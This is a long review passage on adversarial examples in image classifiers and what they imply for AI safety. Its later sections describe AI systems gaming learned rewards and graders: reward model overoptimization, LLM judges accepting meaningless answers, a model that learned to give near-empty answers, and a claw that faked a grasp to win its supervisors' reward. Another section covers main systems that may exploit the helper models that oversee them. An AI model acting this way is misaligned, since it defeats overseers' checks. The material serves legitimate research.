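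| Abstract patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Digits from the 2016 attack | 9 | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs altered in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

For the 2016 digits, the overlap between people's answers and the network's is real but small, at about five percentage points above chance. In the photographs, the altered corner sometimes resembled a small version of the object in the network's label, which makes the agreement there less surprising.

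Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. One pattern, which a network labelled a volcano, contained a bright orange curve. "Volcano" was an easy guess when the other options were random objects. The researchers then offered alternatives that also fit each image, which for the orange curve were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Average agreement with the network across ten such images fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. The network had 1,000 labels to choose from and was more than 99% confident in its answer.

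They had picked these alternatives by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% is a low estimate of agreement in general. Their other experiments avoid this problem. They made new static images with a standard attack, and people matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance. Images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were no easier for people to interpret than images that fooled fewer. Transfer between networks is therefore poor evidence that people use the same features as the networks.

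### Brief glimpses

These experiments asked people to guess a label, often for an image that showed no recognizable object. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, including Papernot and Goodfellow, instead tested whether perturbations cause people to misidentify ordinary photographs.

The researchers made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, since these seemed more likely to fool people too. They also added a layer to the networks that blurred the picture toward its edges, as the eye does. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which was noticeable but did not change what the picture showed. The 38 participants saw each image for about 0.07 seconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

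Any added noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so for comparison Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. Flipping keeps the amount and kind of noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the originals succeeded on 57% to 89%. Most people also made more mistakes with the originals (22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage).

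In another test, neither option was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks more likely to label it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the attack's target class more than half the time, which extra blur or noise alone would not explain.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that the original perturbations raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped ones, in an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. They also ran the cat and dog test with no time limit, and people made mistakes on 13.5% of the images, compared with 8.9% for the flipped version. They accept that part of the effect may come from perturbations hiding details that people need.

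Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons why people usually resist these attacks when they have more time. The brain has many feedback connections that the networks lack, and these may correct the mistake. Alternatively, people may be vulnerable to other perturbations that these networks cannot be used to find.

### Very small changes with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much smaller perturbations. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, side by side, for as long as they wanted. A photograph of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. In some blocks of trials, the researchers asked which picture was more cat-like, and in others which was more truck-like. People gave different answers to the two questions about the same pair, so they could not simply have been choosing the sharper or less distorted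 image.

When pixel values changed by at most 2 out of 255, the 389 participants chose the picture that the attack predicted on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. Averaged over perturbation sizes from 2 to 16, the participants were about 5 to 7 points above chance.

The question makes the effect easier to detect because people have to choose one of two pictures, neither of which shows a cat or a truck. When they only had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few mistakes, even with changes of 16. The experiment shows that people pick up some of the same information as networks from tiny changes, but it rarely affects what they think the picture shows.

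### Texture and shape

A difference between human and machine vision can also involve features that everyone can see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 classes and showed them to people for 0.3 seconds each. The measure they used, shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two objects:

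shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard image network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three others. Most of the networks usually classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

Texture is often enough to do well on ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, included the right label in its top five predictions for 70.0% of images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted the training images in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the object. The same ResNet-50 design trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture was not built in.

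The test has weaknesses, though. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the mixed images are also hard to make out. In a study with 88 participants, agreement about the texture was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised an ordinary network's shape bias about as much as retraining it on repainted images.

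Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with clearer images that show shape and texture separately. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% on the older test when they could choose from every label. These networks can evidently use shape more than the older test suggested, although they still recognise textures better.

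Newer designs and training methods have narrowed the gap. Veerabadran and colleagues measured a shape bias of 46.9% for a network based on self-attention, which compares distant parts of an image directly, and 41.7% for a convolutional network with similar accuracy. When people chose between perturbations made with the two networks, they more often judged the self-attention network's to be closer to the target class. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that using language to guide the training of small vision models shifted them markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training modelled on how human vision develops. According to Reznik and colleagues, a 2024 study by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos found that classifiers built from text-to-image generators had a human-like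 shape bias and made mistakes similar to people's.

These results do not cover the leading commercial vision-language models of 2026. Whatever mix of shape and texture those models use, Zhao and colleagues showed with their attacks that the models still respond strongly to changes that barely affect people.

### Images that only the network recognises

Researchers have also looked for the reverse of adversarial examples, images that look different to people but the same to a network.

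In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues studied model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same values inside a network as a natural image does but may look nothing like it. Researchers can make one by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the values in a chosen layer match. People often cannot recognise the result. Reznik and colleagues report that other networks tended to have trouble recognising the same metamers as people did. Much of what a network discards is therefore specific to that network, and would not show up in a comparison of human vision with networks in general.

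Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts from a correctly classified photograph and makes a large change that leaves the network's answer the same. The attack reverses the usual constraint:

size of the change > ε, while the network's label stays correct

At each step, the algorithm adjusts the image to keep the network's confidence high, and moves it further from the original if it is still too close. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 change of 16, the images turned into coloured noise, but the network still classified all of them correctly with almost complete confidence. For comparison, RobustBench uses an L2 limit of 0.5 on the same dataset.

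Only five people took part, so the evidence about human perception is weak. Borji mainly used a second network in place of people, and its accuracy fell to 48.5%. Random noise of the same size reduced that network's accuracy more, to about 15%, so the attack had preserved some of the object. Keeping the original label may not be a mistake, since the image started as a photograph of that object, but complete confidence in it is harder to defend when so little of the object remains visible.

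Adversarial training did not prevent this. It penalises a network for changing its answer after a small change to the image, but not for keeping the same answer after a large one.

### Why robust networks come closer to human vision

Adversarial training does bring networks closer to human perception in another way. An attacker can make an ordinary network classify a dog as a bird by adding what looks like faint noise. The same attack on an adversarially trained network tends to add shapes that look like parts of a bird.

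The two-number example from the previous section helps explain this. The most accurate classifier relies mainly on the small, consistent difference between the classes, so its gradient points almost entirely along that difference. A classifier trained to withstand small changes has to rely on the large, noisy difference, so its gradient points along that one instead. In photographs, differences large enough to survive an attack are more likely to be visible to people.

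In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether such perturbations change what people report seeing. They altered photographs using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. People saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The largest perturbations had an L2 size of 30, the same as changing every colour value by about 8% of its range. People can normally still recognise a picture with random noise of that size.

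Perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect on people. When the perturbations came from a network trained to withstand an L2 change of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph from the target category, with the same limit on the total change, had no such effect. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

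One could say that such a perturbation fools people, or that it adds a faint but real bird to the picture. Either way, the robust network, unlike the ordinary one, produced changes that matter to human vision. But the perturbation had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as it misled a second robust network.

Training networks to withstand larger perturbations did not keep bringing them closer to human perception. Perturbations from a network trained to withstand an L2 change of 10 affected people less, for their size, than those from the network trained to withstand a change of 3.

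### Where robust networks and people still disagree

A perturbation that works on both people and a robust network shows that the two share some features, but they may still draw the boundaries between classes in different places. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people will disagree about how to classify an image on a network's boundary, and uses such images to study how perception differs between individuals.

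Reznik and colleagues instead used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. They made 1,008 of these images using pairs drawn from four robust ImageNet networks. Sixty participants then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

The networks matched individual participants' answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer among the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because the two networks tested on each image always gave opposite answers. One network could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. Agreement stayed close to 50% even on images that all ten participants put in the same class.

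A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, well above chance, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These figures probably overstate the disagreement on ordinary photographs, because the images were chosen for dividing robust networks.

The more robust of these 17 networks did not agree with people noticeably more often, although a weak link would be hard to detect with so few networks. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to the training images, and many of the generated pictures were far from any photograph, though people still largely agreed about what they showed. The mostly unrecognisable images that Salvatore and colleagues sampled from robust CIFAR-10 networks also suggest that robust networks can differ from people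 on images far from the training data.

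## From misclassified images to doubts about learned decision rules, 2016 to 2026

Some researchers treat adversarial examples as evidence about learned systems in general, including systems that nobody is attacking. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On test data, a classifier's answers match people's judgement.
2. Close to the test inputs are others that people still classify correctly and the classifier gets wrong.
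3. The classifier has therefore learned a rule that differs from the human concept.
4. Its agreement with people in testing therefore does not justify relying on it elsewhere.

### How far the attacks support the argument

Experiments have repeatedly shown that image classifiers do well on test data and fail on slightly altered images. They have therefore learned a different rule from the intended one, at least in the narrow sense that the two rules give different answers for some images. A test can miss this difference. Papernot and colleagues trained a two-input network to compute AND, and a test at the four corners of the input square would find no errors, but the network gives wrong answers along part of one edge.

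A few mistakes are weak evidence that a network lacks a concept altogether, since a person can know what a cat is and still misjudge one in poor light. Stronger evidence would show that the mistakes result from the features the network uses to classify images. The experiments on non-robust features support this explanation, as do the noise images that networks confidently label as cats.

Whether a test score justifies relying on the classifier depends on where the new inputs come from. If they come from the same source as the test data, the score is good evidence whatever rule the network uses. The 2016 digit classifier got 99.41% of 10,000 test images right, so its error rate on further images of the same kind is very likely between 0.4% and 0.8%. Adversarial examples do not change that estimate. The score is weaker evidence about inputs from a different source, such as a new hospital scanner,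 and almost no evidence about inputs that a person or program has picked because they produce a particular answer.

### Adversarial examples in writing on AI safety

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) cited adversarial examples as one reason reward hacking can occur. In reward hacking, a system that learns by trial and error earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. To reward something abstract, designers may need a neural network to recognise it, and such networks "can be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples". A learned reward could also have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension".

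The argument by Amodei and colleagues requires only that the learned reward is far too high for some inputs and that the system in training benefits from finding them. They did not claim that networks fail to learn human concepts. They suggested adversarial training as a remedy but warned that it would address only some kinds of reward hacking.

Ilyas went further, telling Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that his group's work on non-robust features underlined "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

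Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, applied the argument to plans for alignment, or making an AI system act as people intend. Most such plans use a second model, a "helper", to train or check the main system. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), they argued that these plans will fail if the main system exploits flaws in the helper. They expected such flaws because they knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. The table gives some of their ratings, which they called subjective.

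| What the helper does | Main system's ability to exploit it | Main system's incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the main system's behaviour during training | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people judge work that is hard to check | Medium | High | High |
| Provides behaviour for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Audits the main system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

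They gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. By "solve" they meant only that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues called adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". They studied the huge sets of images that networks assign to each class. After a decade of research, nobody has made networks classify images correctly across the enormous space of possible pictures. The researchers wrote that making AI systems act on human values across all possible images and texts may be even harder.

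This is an argument by analogy, since the experiments tested only image classifiers and CLIP. A system can misread a picture without having harmful aims. The analogy is closest where a learned classifier or scorer defines a system's aims, because its mistakes then become mistakes in what the system tries to achieve.

### When another AI system does the searching

A reward model is a network that scores another system's outputs. Developers usually train it on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, and then adjust the other system to get high scores. Even if nobody intends an attack, this adjustment searches for inputs that the reward model rates highly, much as projected gradient descent searches for images that a classifier gets wrong.

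Suppose one possible answer in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than any good answer. A test on 1,000 random answers would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. But if the system generates 10,000 answers and submits the highest-scoring one, it will submit a bad answer about 63% of the time.

Salvatore and colleagues ran a search of this kind on CLIP. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", while random noise scores about 0.25. The search adjusted the noise until each image scored at least 0.6, twice the typical photograph's score, but the images still looked like noise.

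CLIP was not serving as a reward model here, and the search could set every pixel freely, while most systems have less freedom. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an agent can exploit such an input only if it can make that input occur in its environment. The paper also lists successful cases of training on a learned reward, including Atari games and simulated motor control. But a language model is less restricted than a robot because it writes the text that the reward model scores.

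*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how far such a search can go wrong. To avoid the cost of human judges, the researchers let one "gold" reward model stand in for them. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, and then optimised a system against the proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For the method of generating many answers and keeping the best, they fitted this formula:

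gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the system's outputs have moved from where they started, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to its starting value of 0 when d is 4. Optimising a larger system led to a very similar gap between the proxy and gold scores. Penalising the system for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

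The gold judge was a model, so the experiment does not show how people would have rated the answers. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that language models trained on human feedback often produce text that the reward model scores very highly and people rate badly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

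Developers also use language models to grade answers during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a wide range of these graders, including leading models of the time, accepted some meaningless answers as correct. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes a model that found such a weakness on its own during training and ended up giving almost empty answers.

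### Superhuman Go programs

Attacks on programs that play the board game Go are evidence against the idea that such failures reflect immature technology and will disappear as systems become more capable. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to defeat KataGo. The opponent practised against a fixed copy of the program and could run its network on any position, but could not read its weights.

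Wang and colleagues' first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. They then trained a new opponent against KataGo with this rule in place, and it won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and capturing the ring.

KataGo explores possible continuations before each move, and its search budget is measured in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacking program took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

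The opponent is weak enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

The attack uses legal moves instead of small perturbations, but the failure is similar because people can easily see the danger that KataGo fails to detect. KataGo's method of judging whether a group of stones is safe works in ordinary games but fails when the stones form a ring. This is unusually direct evidence that a system can perform extremely well without having learned a concept that amateurs pick up quickly.

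Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to a small share of its training games. For the second, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new opponent. For the third, they built a program around a vision transformer, which compares distant parts of the board directly, in case KataGo's convolutional network was judging groups too locally. They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

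| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
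| Same program and opponent | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help, since KataGo learned to beat the original attack with little computing and the nine rounds made new attacks harder to find. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a way to generate many different attacks with less computing might eventually produce a robust program. But each defended program still lost to some variant of the ring, and people find these variants no harder to handle than the original.

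Tseng and colleagues argued that Go should have been an easy case for robustness, because an attacker has few options on each turn and a Go program does not have to trade ordinary strength for robustness, as an image classifier may have to trade accuracy. But Wang and colleagues accepted that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, because they learn mainly by playing against themselves and may never reach the positions that would expose a shared blind spot. The results show that great skill does not guarantee robustness, though they cover only one game and KataGo versions up to May 2024.

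### Rare failures and random noise

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for models that resist attack. A network may never receive the worst input if nobody is looking for it. Current defences are also costly and lower accuracy, and other design choices may reduce the risk.

On this view, a better measure is probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier f stays correct when the perturbation δ is random:

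probabilistic robustness at x = probability that f(x + δ) gives the correct class

The toy classifier from the earlier sections is not robust to an attacker at (0.6, 0.3), because changing each feature by up to 0.05 can make it return the wrong class. If both changes are instead random, with every value from -0.05 to 0.05 equally likely, only 3.3% of perturbations cause an error, so the classifier's probabilistic robustness there is 96.7%.

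*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on both measures, using 229 models. Adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it, but those methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images. That accuracy will matter more to many users who don't face an attacker.

KataGo's history supports both sides. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the ring before their attack. The flaw therefore did little harm in ordinary use, but it also went unnoticed for years. Once the researchers published the attack, other players used it to beat several leading programs.

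Probabilistic robustness is a sensible measure when changes are random and the tester knows roughly what they look like. It gives little reassurance about a reward model, because training steers the system being scored towards whatever scores highly, even if that would rarely occur by chance.

### People make mistakes too

Some perturbations also mislead people, especially when they see an image only briefly. Gleave and colleagues considered the possibility that people also have adversarial examples, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive. If so, a network's errors on slightly altered inputs cannot prove that it lacks a concept, since the same reasoning would imply that people lack their concepts too.

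This is a good reason to be careful about claiming what networks have or have not understood, but a weaker reason to trust them again. Unlike a person, a network can be copied, so an attacker can test millions of inputs on the copy and reuse whatever works.

Human errors can also make the problem with learned rewards worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a system that people trained to grasp a ball with a robotic claw. It instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the supervisors rewarded it. Asking the same people to check the reward would not have exposed the mistake.

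### Knowledge that people cannot see

The philosopher Cameron Buckner challenged the assumption that a learned decision rule is worse because it differs from the human one. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he took the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that networks detect patterns useful for prediction but invisible to people. He connected these patterns to a puzzle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

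Goodman defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every green emerald found before that time fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", so the observations alone cannot explain why people expect the next one to be green. A classifier's test data have the same limitation, since many different rules can fit them equally well. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust those similarities. Buckner pointed out that this does not show that other ways of grouping things must fail. Networks that group things differently might detect patterns that people would miss, for example in protein folding or in Go strategies that span the whole board.

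A pattern can be useful for prediction and still be an artefact, produced by the instrument as it processes the signal. Buckner's examples include lens flares in photographs and the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a signal with a sudden jump overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but the sum has the wrong value there. Buckner argued that researchers need a theory of the artefacts of deep learning before they can tell which inhuman features are real patterns in the world and which come from the networks.

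It matters less that a classifier uses different features than people do when its answers can be checked independently. Biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one, so a network may use any features that keep giving correct predictions. A reward model, however, is supposed to predict what people would approve of, so relying on a pattern they would reject on inspection is an error, even if that pattern predicted their choices well in the training data.
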